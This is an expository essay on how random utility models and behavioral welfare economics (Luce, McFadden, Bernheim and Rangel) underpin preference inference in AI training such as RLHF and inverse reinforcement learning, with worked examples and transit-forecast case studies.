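# Random Utility Models and Behavioral Welfare Economics as Precedents for AI Preference Inference

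## Writing down how preferences produce choices: Luce, McFadden and the Boltzmann model

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they choose. Economists do it when they use commuters' trips to estimate how much commuters value an hour of travel time. AI developers do it when they train a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Most of the AI work relies on the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better options more often, and the odds of choosing one option over another grow exponentially with the difference in their value. Psychologists and economists derived this formula, which economists call the logit, decades earlier. They also fitted it to data, found where it fails, and argued over whether a biased choice can show what is good for the person who made it.

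A menu is the set of options a person chooses from on one occasion. Utility is a number representing how much the person values an option; AI papers usually call it reward. Revealed preference is the economists' idea that choices from menus show which options a person values more. Someone who takes tea when coffee is also on the menu reveals a preference for tea, and enough such choices yield a ranking of all the options.

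People choose inconsistently. A person who takes tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday from the same menu has revealed contradictory preferences. To learn from both choices, an analyst needs a choice rule, a formula that turns the utilities of the options on a menu into the probability of choosing each. The analyst can then look for the utilities that make the observed choices most probable under that rule.

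### Luce's axiom

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed such a rule in 1959, in *Individual Choice Behavior*, starting from a single axiom. Under this axiom, the probability of choosing x from part of a menu equals the probability of choosing x from the full menu, given that the choice from the full menu is in that part. The odds between two options therefore stay the same when other options are added or removed, a property known as independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

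Constant odds are enough to produce a formula, provided no option has a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Pick any option r as a yardstick and let v(x) stand for the odds of choosing x rather than r. Since the odds are the same on every menu, P(x)/P(y) = v(x)/v(y) wherever x and y appear together, or equivalently P(y) = P(x) · v(y)/v(x). Now add this up over every option y on the menu. The left side comes to 1, because the person chooses something, and therefore

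P(x) = v(x) / Σ v(y),

where the sum runs over the menu. Choices determine the v numbers up to a common multiple.

Every v is positive, and every positive number is the exponential of some other number. Writing v(x) = exp(βu(x)), with u for utility, gives the Boltzmann model:

P(x) = exp(βu(x)) / Σ exp(βu(y)).

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses the better option. We can see its effect in a choice among three options with utilities 2, 1 and 0.

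| Utility of the option | Probability at β = 0 | at β = 1 | at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

At β = 1, the odds of choosing the best option over the middle one are about 2.7 to 1. Removing the worst option changes their probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27, which leaves those odds unchanged.

Substituting v = exp(βu) only relabels Luce's numbers. It becomes an assumption once u has a meaning of its own, such as minutes saved or points in a game, because the odds of choosing one option over another must then grow exponentially with the difference in that quantity. Luce's model already assumes that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is available, which is doubtful when some options closely resemble others.

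### Thurstone, Marschak and McFadden

The same formula can also be derived from a model in which people always choose what seems best to them at the moment. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone suggested in 1927 that each option calls up a value that varies from one occasion to the next, and that the person picks the option with the highest value. This is a random utility model, in which each option's value is the sum of a fixed utility and a random term. Thurstone provisionally gave the random term a normal distribution. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, quotes his remark that triangular and other distributions "might be tried."

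In *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), McFadden credits the economist Jacob Marschak with bringing both psychologists' ideas into economics in 1960, partly in work with H. D. Block. Block and Marschak proved that some random utility model lies behind every Luce rule, though their proof did not specify the noise distribution. They also studied the converse problem of which choice probabilities could come from people who maximize utility. With three options, any one ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "1 beats 2", "2 beats 3" and "3 beats 1", so across a population the three probabilities can sum to at most 2. If 70% of people take 1 over 2, 70% take 2 over 3 and 70% take 3 over 1, the sum is 2.1, which no mixture of consistent rankings can produce. McFadden and Marcel Richter generalized the condition to any number of options. It extends revealed preference from single choices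 to probabilities, but checking it in full is unmanageable with more than a handful of options.

Around 1970, planners forecast traffic from flows between zones of a city. The economist Daniel McFadden wanted a practical way to forecast it from individual travelers' choices, such as whether to take the bus. Economic theory offered little help with choices of that kind. *Economic Choices* (McFadden, 2000) explains that economists had tied theory to average behavior and attributed departures from it to errors in the data. McFadden made the variation in behavior part of the theory, drawing on "work in psychology by Thurstone, Marschak, and Luce," according to a first-person account in Access Magazine.

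The result was the conditional logit, published in 1974. Each traveler's utility from an option has a component that depends on things the analyst can measure, such as travel time and cost, and a random term specific to that traveler. Economists tend to interpret the random term as factors the analyst cannot observe, while psychologists tend to interpret it as variability in the chooser. The analyst uses maximum likelihood to estimate how much weight travelers give to time and cost. Logit formulas for several options were already in use. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2000), in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden*, judged that the new contribution was the derivation from an economic theory of how a population chooses.

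That derivation needs the random terms to be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, also known as the type-I extreme-value distribution, for which the probability of a draw below x is exp(−exp(−x)). In older papers, Yellott calls it "double exponential" and McFadden (1976) calls it "Weibull." A short proof by Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley, which Yellott reproduces, shows why the Gumbel works. In what follows, β = 1 and u = ln v.

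1. A Gumbel draw is minus the logarithm of an exponential waiting time Y, the time until an alarm goes off when it is equally likely to do so at every moment.
2. The option's total value is therefore ln v − ln Y, or ln(v/Y). The person picks the option with the largest v/Y, which is the option with the smallest Y/v.
3. Dividing a waiting time by v gives an alarm that goes off at v times the rate. The menu has become a row of alarms with rates v, and the person picks whichever sounds first.
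4. An alarm sounds first with a probability equal to its share of the total rate, v(x) / Σ v(y). That is Luce's rule.

A larger β means less noise. The standard deviation of the random term is about 1.28/β, so at β = 1 it exceeds the gap of 1 between neighboring options in the table, and at β = 2 it is about two thirds of that gap. As β grows without limit, the noise vanishes and the person always takes the best option.

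### When the noise has to be Gumbel

Holman and Marley had shown that Gumbel noise is sufficient for Luce's axiom. Yellott showed when it is also necessary. The theorem covers models that add random terms to fixed utilities, where the terms are independent and have the same distribution for every option. The difference between two terms must also have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function over the whole number line, which excludes noise bounded both above and below. Under these conditions, a model with at least three options satisfies Luce's axiom on every menu of two or more if and only if the noise is Gumbel. This is because choices among three options determine the joint distribution of the differences between the random terms, and in the Gumbel case those differences determine the noise distribution except for its location and scale.

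The requirement of three options matters for AI because most AI preference data come in pairs. Ernest Adams and Samuel Messick proved in 1957 that, for pairs, Luce's axiom requires only that the difference between two random terms follow a logistic curve. Distributions other than the Gumbel also have logistic differences. The simplest is its mirror image, the distribution of a Gumbel draw with its sign flipped, because flipping the sign of both random terms only swaps their order in the difference. Another has no obvious relation to the Gumbel and is so contrived that, in Yellott's words, "no one would ever be tempted to use" it. In practice, pairwise data are also poorly suited to distinguishing the Boltzmann model from Thurstone's normal noise, because the two make almost the same predictions for pairs, as Luce showed with a table in 1959. And if the random terms may be correlated, no choice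 data of any kind can identify their distribution.

Yellott also found a more intuitive way to derive the Gumbel distribution. Suppose a person chooses among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, then among ten identical copies of each. It seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should not change. This condition is weaker than Luce's axiom, yet among the models the theorem covers, only those with Gumbel noise satisfy it for every number of copies. They do so because the best of ten Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw shifted upward by a constant, and the shift is the same for coffee, tea and milk.

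The Gumbel distribution is lopsided. As Luce noticed, this means that if people use the same noisy values to choose the best option and the worst, their choices of the best follow the Boltzmann model, but their choices of the worst do not follow that model with the utilities reversed. In the example at β = 1, the reversed formula gives the three options probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 of being chosen as worst, while the noisy values give 0.05, 0.24 and 0.70. An analyst who collects both kinds of choice has to decide which of these models of worst choices to use.

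### The formula in AI

When there are only two options, the Boltzmann model becomes the Bradley-Terry rule, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, seven years before Luce's book. The probability of choosing x over y is 1/(1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y)))), so for a given β it depends only on the gap in utility. With β = 1, x has a 73% chance of being chosen if its utility is 1 higher than y's, and an 88% chance if it is 2 higher.

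AI researchers adopted the general formula in inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of the reward a person is pursuing from their behavior. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart et al., 2008) treats a whole course of action, such as a driver's route, as one option. In the simplest case, the probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

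The justification in their title, maximum entropy, differs from both Luce's and McFadden's. Suppose an analyst has recorded only an average, such as the average share of a trip that drivers spend on highways. Many probability distributions over routes match that average. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the one with the largest entropy, −Σ P(x) ln P(x), which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. This choice assumes no more than the average requires. If f(x) is the quantity with the known average, the maximum lies where ln P(x) = θf(x) + a constant, with θ chosen to match the average. Hence P(x) is proportional to exp(θf(x)), which is the Boltzmann model with θf in place of βu. In the earlier example, the options people chose had an average utility of 1.58. With that average as its only constraint, this procedure gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

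Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, note that when reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting a Boltzmann model by maximum likelihood is the mathematical dual of this maximum-entropy problem. But the maximum-entropy principle is a rule of caution for the analyst and does not imply that people make errors at these rates. The resulting model also depends on which averages the analyst chose to match.

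In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) used the pairwise rule to fit a reward model to people's comparisons of two short clips of an agent's behavior. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same idea to pairs of answers from a language model. In Zeng and colleagues' version, developers choose the reward model r that minimizes −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), averaged over the labeled pairs, where σ is the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry rule with β = 1. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the preferred answer one point lower.

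Developers then train the language model to earn high reward, less a penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal solution gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/c), where r is the answer's reward and c is the weight on the penalty. The exponential formula therefore appears twice in RLHF, as a model of the people who label answers and as a description of the system that training aims to produce. At the ideal solution, the difference in reward between two answers equals c times the difference in how much training has raised their log-probabilities. Direct preference optimization, a widely used shortcut, puts that expression into the loss for predicting labelers' choices, so developers don't need a separate reward model.

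Zeng and colleagues derive the pairwise rule from reward plus independent Gumbel noise, and they cite its sources, including Thurstone's 1927 paper, Luce's book and a 1974 paper by McFadden on urban travel demand. But in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) describes the foundational results as "sparsely cited" in reinforcement learning. In 1987, the economist John Rust combined Gumbel noise with forward-looking decisions to model sequences of choices, and arrived at an equation that reinforcement learning researchers took up decades later.

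### What Pitis derives

That equation, the soft Bellman equation, gives the value of having a menu of options to choose from. In many algorithms, an artificial agent chooses according to the Boltzmann model and receives a bonus for the entropy of its choices. The value of a menu is then (1/β) ln Σ exp(βu(x)), where u(x) now includes the value of everything that follows from taking x. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the average utility is 1.58 and the entropy bonus is 0.83, so the menu is worth 2.41, more than its best option.

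This conflicts with expected utility theory, whose independence axiom implies that a lottery is worth the average of its outcomes, here 1.58. The same axiom underlies the standard way of defining reward for such agents. Researchers had defended the Boltzmann model because it helps agents explore, makes them robust and smooths optimization, but these are reasons to use some kind of randomness, not the exponential formula in particular. Luce's axiom implies that formula, but only for one choice at a time, and it doesn't give a value for the menu. Researchers still lacked a full derivation, from axioms, of the equations the algorithms use.

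Pitis separates chance from choice. The independence axiom applies to what the environment does to the agent, and two versions of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) apply to the agent's own choices.

In the version for probabilities, the odds between two actions are a function ψ(d) of only the difference d between their utilities. With three actions, the odds of a against b times the odds of b against c must equal the odds of a against c, so ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), where d₁ is the utility difference between a and b, and d₂ is the difference between b and c. Exponentials are the only increasing functions with that property. Assuming that the odds depend only on utility differences is stronger than Luce's axiom, because it ties the odds to a utility scale that already exists.

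In the new version for values, the probability of an action depends only on how much the menu's value would fall if that action were removed. In the example, removing the worst option lowers the menu's value by 0.094, and the probability of choosing that option is 1 − exp(−0.094), or 0.09. Pitis adds two mild conditions: better actions have higher probability, and improving an action never makes the menu worse. Together, these axioms imply the Boltzmann model, the entropy bonus and the soft Bellman equation.

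The result depends heavily on the value version of IIA, as Pitis acknowledges, and the axioms assume that being able to choose has value. They also do not determine β. Doubling every utility and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so a claim about the right β is meaningless until someone fixes the scale of reward.

The larger limitation for preference inference is that Pitis proposes the axioms as principles for designing agents, whereas Luce was trying to describe people. Accepting the axioms gives an engineer a reason to build a Boltzmann agent, but doesn't by itself give a reason to think that the person labeling the agent's answers is a Boltzmann agent too. The proof also needs at least three actions. With two, any increasing function of the difference in utility satisfies IIA, so for the pairwise comparisons of RLHF the exponential form remains an assumption that only evidence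 on how labelers choose could support.

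## Fitting the choice rule and testing it

Analysts usually fit the Boltzmann model's utilities, or the weights behind them, by maximum likelihood. If 73 out of 100 people choose x over y, the logarithm of the probability of those choices is 73 ln p + 27 ln(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of choosing x. This is largest at p = 0.73, so the fitted value of β times the utility gap is ln(73/27), or about 1.

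A close fit may be no evidence for the model, because the model can fit any choices on some sets of menus. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection of Menus*, worked out when choices can contradict it. Suppose people choose between a and d, between b and d, and between c and d. Whatever they choose, some set of utilities reproduces the frequencies exactly. Once they also choose from a menu of a, b and c, the model can fail. For example, if people choose a over d more often than they choose b over d, the model holds only if they also choose a more often than b from the menu of three.

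### The BART forecast

A harder test is to forecast choices that nobody has made yet. McFadden's team did this for Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the rail system then under construction around San Francisco. They surveyed commuters before the trains ran and interviewed the same people again in 1975. According to McFadden in ACCESS Magazine, the official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. His team's models predicted 6.3%, and the actual share was 6.2%. BART's first forecast of total ridership in 1975 was also too high, at 258,500 riders, almost twice the actual 131,400 (ACCESS Magazine, 2016).

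Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*, fitted a logit to the choices of 771 workers who could drive alone, share a car or take a bus. To forecast BART use, Train calculated the utility of each way of using BART from its times and costs, with the weights fitted to the older options, and added the BART options to the menu. Adding options this way relies on independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

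| Way of getting to work | Predicted share (%) | Actual share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2 | 59.5 |
| Carpool | 21.0 | 21.6 |
| Bus, reached on foot | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| Bus, reached by car | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5 | 0.6 |
| BART, reached by bus | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| BART, reached by car | 3.9 | 5.2 |

The three BART rows add up to 12.3% predicted and 6.8% actual, so this model predicted almost twice the actual share. Nearly all of the error comes from people walking to BART, which only four people in the later sample did. Without those four, the actual BART share is 6.2%, the same as McFadden's figure, which suggests that the famous comparison leaves walkers out. McFadden concedes that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons," having overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and their use of buses.

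Train traced part of the error to the data. The walking times for 1975 came from a simulation of the transit network planned for 1980, which had more bus lines and therefore shorter walks. Walking to BART also seems to have had drawbacks that the model did not measure, because a model fitted after the system opened gave that option a significantly lower utility than its times and costs implied. McCarthy (1982) found more favorable results with other before-and-after data from the same region. The weights estimated before BART opened still held afterward, and predictions were generally accurate once the model was updated to account for BART. The logit could therefore forecast well, but its forecasts for a new option depended on guesses about that option's unmeasured attributes.

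### Similar options

Train also suspected IIA itself. The economist Gerard Debreu had objected to it in 1960, with an example that is now usually about buses. Suppose commuters split evenly between driving and a blue bus. The operator then adds a red bus, identical except for its color. If commuters were offered only two of the three options, they would split evenly between them, whichever two they were. The logit can match those even splits only by giving all three options the same utility, so it predicts that 1/3 of commuters will choose each. But hardly anyone would stop driving because of a new bus color, so it is far more plausible that 1/2 would drive and 1/4 would take each bus.

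The trouble arises because the logit draws an independent random term for each bus, although almost anything that makes the blue bus more attractive to a commuter today, such as rain or a broken-down car, would do the same for the red bus.

One remedy is the nested logit, which groups similar options into nests and allows their random terms to be correlated. With β = 1, a nest is worth λ ln Σ exp(u/λ), where the sum runs over the nest's options and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how independent those options' random terms are. The commuter chooses among nests by the logit formula, then among the options in the chosen nest by the same formula with utilities divided by λ. If the buses share a nest and all three options have utility 0, the probability of driving is 1/(1 + 2^λ). This is 1/3 at λ = 1, where the nested and ordinary logits coincide, rises to 0.41 at λ = 0.5, and approaches 1/2 as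 λ approaches 0.

Train tried a model of this kind on the BART data, with transit as one nest. The ordinary logit had overpredicted total transit use by 37%, and the nested version still overpredicted it by 22%. So IIA accounted for some of the error, but most of it remained.

An analyst who uses nests has to decide which options belong together. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) argues that this depends on the chooser. To someone who cares mainly about color, a red bus and a blue bus are not duplicates. The paper's attribute rule treats each option as a bundle of attributes, which the analyst infers from choices. A person first picks an attribute, with probability proportional to its value, and then picks among the options that have it. If being a bus is worth 3 and being a train is worth 2, the person chooses a bus over a train 60% of the time.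 With three buses on the menu, each bus is chosen 20% of the time and the train still 40%. Luce's rule with the same values would reduce the train's share to 18%.

The attribute rule also handles partial overlap. Suppose a traveler is equally interested in two destinations, and airline r flies to both while s flies only to the first and t only to the second. Between r and s, the traveler chooses r with probability 3/4, always choosing it for the second destination and half the time for the first. With all three airlines available, r's probability is 1/2, whereas Luce's rule would require 3/5. Gul and colleagues prove that every attribute rule is also a random utility model, and that attribute rules can approximate any random utility model as closely as desired. The attribute rule is therefore almost as general as random utility, but this flexibility also makes it harder to refute.

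Debreu's problem also arises in robotics, because paths through space are never cleanly separate options. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) adapts the attribute rule to paths. In its model, LESS, the probability of choosing a path is proportional to the exponential of the path's reward, divided by a measure of how many similar paths there are. In an online study testing the model, people chose a path around an obstacle. When one path went left and one right, 47.5% of participants chose left. Other participants saw the same left path and three similar paths on the right, and 41% of them chose left. For this second group, the Boltzmann model had predicted 23% and LESS 47.5%.

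Only 37 people were in the group with the extra paths, so the result rules out the Boltzmann prediction more convincingly than it confirms LESS. People also favored one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicted. The Boltzmann model's error still matters for a robot that learns from demonstrations, because the model gives a path with many near-copies a low probability even if its reward is high. The robot therefore learns too little from seeing someone choose that path, and too much from seeing someone choose an unusual one. When Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm, LESS gave more consistent results from single demonstrations in most of the tasks. When all 12 demonstrations were pooled, the Boltzmann model was more consistent, but the researchers could not tell whether it was also more accurate.

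Language has even more near-duplicates than robot paths do, since any answer can be reworded. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) tested how reward models handle this when labelers choose from menus of more than two answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and GPT-4 simulated labelers who chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs of answers picked the preferred answer in around 70% of test cases. A second reward model, trained on menus of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, had an accuracy below 50%, which is worse than guessing.

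The arithmetic is the same as in the red-bus, blue-bus example. Three similar GPT-4 answers share 70% of the choices, or about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. A logit fitted to those shares assigns the GPT-3.5 answer the highest utility. The experiment used one prompt and no human labelers, but Xu and colleagues also proved that the reversal occurs more generally when a menu contains enough answers of the popular kind.

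Standard RLHF largely avoids this problem because it learns from pairwise comparisons, but some other training methods do not. Inclusive learning, for example, is meant to make a model's answers reflect the spread of opinion among users. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea, which has 10 possible wordings, and 40% prefer another, which has 100. The method matches the 60:40 split between each wording of the first idea and each wording of the second, so with enough data the trained model expresses the more popular idea only 13% of the time. Since a long answer can be worded in more ways than a short one, Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favor long answers.

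Pairwise choices avoid the problem because they leave out the evidence of similarity. In the bus example, all three pairs split evenly, which is consistent both with three-way shares of 1/3 each and with shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for normal random terms that may be correlated. No matter how many pairwise choices an analyst collects, infinitely many patterns of correlation fit them equally well. Choices of the best of three are enough to recover both the average utilities and the correlations, up to a shift and a change of scale. Knowing the correlations lets an analyst predict what a particular user will like from that user's earlier choices, and the method improved such predictions on several real datasets.

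Developers often have richer data than pairs and discard some of it. Tang and Feng (2025) point out that OpenAI's InstructGPT project collected rankings of several answers and broke them up into pairs. Their paper, *Beyond Pairwise*, treats training a language model as fitting a choice model by maximum likelihood, with direct preference optimization as the special case of a Boltzmann model on pairs. Developers can then also train on labelers' picks of the best of several answers or rankings of the top few. In tests on two open-weight models, training on such choices beat competing methods on standard benchmarks.

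Tang and Feng mention nested logit as a model developers could use in this framework, but the utility-based model they fit is the ordinary logit. For choosing the best of several answers, their training objective is essentially the one Xu and colleagues had shown can reward the less popular kind of answer. Their other model uses rankings instead of utilities and did especially well in the tests. AI researchers have rediscovered the economists' objection and have begun to adopt the economists' remedies, but they don't always apply them where they are needed.

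### The scale of utility

Even when the formula is right, choices reveal only the product of β and utility, so a 73% choice rate fits both a utility gap of 1 at β = 1 and a gap of 2 at β = 0.5.

This rarely matters for one person's choices, because the ranking of the options and the ratios between weights are the same either way. In Train's model, each minute of walking had a weight of −0.0689, and each minute's worth of wages spent on the trip had a weight of −0.0284. Both weights are multiplied by β, which cancels when one is divided by the other. The ratio shows that commuters valued a minute of walking time at 243% of what they earned in a minute.

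The value of β matters when an analyst pools different people. Suppose one labeler prefers answer x to answer y 73% of the time, and another prefers y to x 88% of the time. If both have β = 1, their utility gaps are 1 and 2, so y has the higher total utility. But the second labeler may just be more careful. If that labeler has β = 2, both gaps are 1 and the answers tie. The analyst can't tell from the choices alone whether the second labeler has a stronger preference or answers more carefully.

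The same difficulty arises with different kinds of evidence, such as surveys about imaginary trips and records of real ones. *Stated choice for transportation demand management models*, a 1997 article on forecasting new transport services, uses a scaling factor to represent doubts about whether people would act on their survey answers. In 1993, the marketing researchers Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a way to compare two such datasets. The analyst fits the same weights to both, with a separate scale factor for one of them, and checks whether separate weights would fit much better. If not, the datasets differ only in scale, and the analyst can pool them after adjusting for it.

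Another solution is to measure utility in money, as McFadden (2017) does in *Foundations of Welfare Economics and Product Market Applications*, so that a one-dollar price increase lowers an option's utility by exactly 1. The analyst can then estimate the size of the noise in dollars. This makes people's utilities comparable in dollars, though a dollar may matter much more to one person than to another.

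AI preference data seldom include prices, and the standard RLHF loss sets β to 1 for every labeler and prompt. Any difference in how reliably people answer therefore ends up in the reward. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues fix the scale by convention, setting the total variance of the utilities equal to the number of items. This is enough to describe one population but does not make separate groups comparable. Tang and Feng come closer to estimating reliability. Their ranking model has a parameter for how widely rankings scatter, which can vary by prompt, and it gives comparisons less weight on prompts where the scatter is wide. The parameter allows for differences between prompts but not between labelers.

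Comparisons between prompts also raise a problem about the zero point of utility. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm show that an analyst can compare the utilities of two options only if a chain of overlapping menus connects them. Labelers in RLHF normally compare answers to the same prompt, so no such chain connects answers to different prompts. If a reward model scores an answer about tax law above an answer about cooking, that ranking comes from how the model generalizes, because no labeler has compared the two.

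### What the noise stands for

So far, the random term has explained why people choose differently. To judge how much a menu of options benefits people, an analyst also has to decide whether the term is part of what they value.

In McFadden's random utility model, the random term is part of the person's utility. A commuter who takes the slower bus has some reason that the analyst cannot see, such as a friend on board, and is better off taking it. The value of a menu is then the expected utility of its best option, including the random term. For the logit, this is the menu value from the soft Bellman equation, (1/β) ln Σ exp(βu), plus a constant. Economists call this formula the log-sum. Dividing it by the utility of an extra dollar of income gives a measure of consumer surplus, as NYU Stern's *Discrete Choice Modeling* explains. McFadden lists Kenneth Small and Harvey Rosen's 1981 article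 among the works that extended welfare economics to choices of this kind.

AI researchers usually treat the random term as error. Bobu and colleagues describe the Boltzmann model as a model of "noisily-rational" people who approximately optimize a reward. On this reading, choosing the slower bus was a mistake, and the value of a menu is the average of u over the options people choose.

Whether a new option helps a person can depend on which of the two readings is correct, even when the choices are identical. In a made-up case with β = 1, a person has one option, of utility 1, and gains another of utility 0, which they then choose 27% of the time. If the noise is taste, the value of the menu rises from 1 to ln(e + 1), or 1.31, because the person chooses the new option when it suits them better. If the noise is error, the value falls from 1 to 0.73, because choosing the new option is always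 a mistake.

Similar options distort the log-sum too. With a car and a blue bus of utility 0 at β = 1, the menu is worth ln 2, or 0.69. Adding a red bus raises this to ln 3, or 1.10, even though the buses differ only in color. A nested logit with λ near 0 gives a gain near zero. An analyst who counts the noise as welfare therefore needs the right pattern of correlations, and cannot learn it from pairwise choices.

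Whether the random terms are tastes or errors matters less for a system that has to give everyone the same answer. If the terms have the same average for every answer, the answer with the highest u is best either way. The distinction matters more when a developer decides whether to offer users a choice of answers, or whether to learn each user's departures from the average. A system should cater to departures that are tastes, but catering to errors would reproduce people's mistakes.

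Some work in each field crosses this division. Xu and colleagues interpret the random terms in RLHF as differences in taste between people, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues define the welfare of a menu as the highest random utility among its options, as McFadden would. Among economists, Gul and colleagues present random choice as the behavior of someone with limited attention or cognitive ability. McFadden now also considers cases in which the utility that drives a purchase differs from the utility the buyer later experiences, a distinction that earlier work on the welfare effects of such choices mostly ignored.

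More choices of the same kind would not show whether the variation comes from error or from differing tastes. Xu and colleagues point out that, because Gumbel noise yields the Boltzmann model, a single type of person who errs can produce exactly the same probabilities as a population with varied tastes. Watching the same person repeatedly helps a little, since fixed differences between people cannot explain why one person's choices change. In one experiment that Gul and colleagues cite, 11 of 12 subjects chose differently when they faced the same menu again. But both a person's tastes and their attention may change between occasions. To tell these apart, an analyst needs evidence from outside the choices, such as what the person knew at the time or whether they later regretted the choice. The analyst also needs such evidence to identify errors that consistently favor one option, because the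 Boltzmann model would count them as utility.

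## Deciding which choices count as evidence of welfare

Suppose a person chooses between fruit and chocolate 200 times. In 100 of these choices the snack is for the next day, and the person picks fruit 70 times. In the other 100 the snack is for right away, and the person picks fruit 20 times. A logit fitted to all 200 choices with β = 1 gives fruit a utility advantage of −0.20, so chocolate comes out slightly ahead. Fitting the two sets separately gives +0.85 for the choices made a day ahead and −1.39 for those made on the spot.

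The pooled figure depends on how many choices of each kind the analyst happened to collect. With 300 choices made a day ahead and 100 made on the spot, at the same rates, the figure would be +0.30 and fruit would rank higher. A better model of the noise would not help, because the person's choices differ systematically between the two situations. The analyst has to decide which situation's choices, if either, show what is good for the person.

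Wording can have effects just as large. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, recount an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the researchers described a program as saving 200 people, 72% of subjects preferred it to a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When they told other subjects that 400 people would die under the same program, only 22% preferred it.

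### Bernheim and Rangel's framework

B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008) proposes a way to draw conclusions about welfare from inconsistent choices without first explaining the inconsistency. It describes each choice situation as a menu plus a frame, which it calls an ancillary condition. A frame is a feature of the situation, such as its timing or wording, that can change the choice but is not part of what the person gets.

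Bernheim and Rangel separate frames from options by imagining a planner who chooses on the person's behalf. A red car is still red when someone else picks it, so the planner can take guidance from the color the person would choose. But a planner cannot supply "chocolate that the person chose on the spot." If the time of choosing were part of the option, the planner could learn nothing from the person's own choices, so Bernheim and Rangel treat the time of choosing as a frame. Hunger, by contrast, affects the experience of eating, so it belongs in the description of the snack.

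The analyst next selects a welfare-relevant domain, the set of choice situations that will count as evidence of welfare. Within that domain, x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Bernheim and Rangel call this the unambiguous choice relation and write it x P* y. If all the choices are consistent, P* is the same as ordinary revealed preference. Where choices conflict, P* leaves the options unranked.

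Suppose a person chooses a from {a, b}, b from {b, c}, c from {a, c} and a from {a, b, c}, with no frames involved. The person never chooses b when a is available, so a P* b, and never chooses c when b is available, so b P* c. But P* does not rank a and c, because the person chooses c from {a, c} and a from {a, b, c}. A planner picking from {a, c} could therefore defend either option, even though the person always chooses c from that menu.

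Bernheim and Rangel give a case in which that is reasonable. A shopper buys strawberry jam whenever it is the only flavor or one of two, but buys nothing when there are thirty. These choices are consistent with two explanations. The shopper may be better off without jam when there are thirty flavors, or strawberry may still be best and the number of flavors was overwhelming.

P* cannot contain a cycle. If a P* b, b P* c and c P* a, the person could not choose anything from {a, b, c}, since each option would have another on the menu that rules it out. People do choose something, so the cycle is impossible as long as the domain includes that menu. In the example, the choices from the three pairs would form a cycle on their own, but the choice of a from the full menu breaks it. Because there are no cycles, every finite menu has at least one option that no other option on it outranks.

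P* also ranks as many options as possible without overruling a choice. If another criterion puts x above y, it implies that the person chose badly whenever they chose y from a menu containing x. A criterion that never overrules a choice can therefore put x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, and in that case P* also puts x above y.

### Narrowing the domain

Removing choice situations from the domain can only add rankings to P*, because fewer choices remain to contradict them. If the person always chose fruit a day ahead and chocolate on the spot, an analyst could produce either ranking by removing one kind of choice. Bernheim and Rangel want analysts to state a reason whenever they remove choices.

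The main reason they accept for disregarding a choice is evidence that the person misperceived the options. Their example is an American visitor to London who looks left before stepping into the road, despite knowing that traffic comes from the right. If the visitor steps in front of an unnoticed bus, that is not evidence that the visitor wants to be hit. The analyst should look instead at what the visitor does when paying attention to the traffic.

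Evidence about which choices to trust can come from outside the choices themselves. Suppose someone picks x after hearing the options described, but picks y when part of the description is in writing. If the analyst learns that the room was dark, they have a reason to trust the choice of x, because the person may not have been able to read the written part. Bernheim and Rangel make a similar argument about addiction. They would discount choices that addicts make in the presence of cues that predict rewards, because addictive drugs disrupt the brain system that learns which cues do so.

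None of this helps with the snacks if the person already understands both options. One analyst might trust the choices made a day ahead, when temptation is distant. Another might trust the choices made on the spot, on the grounds that people only properly appreciate a reward when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel hold that choice patterns cannot resolve this dispute, and their framework allows an analyst to count both kinds of choice as evidence and leave fruit and chocolate unranked.

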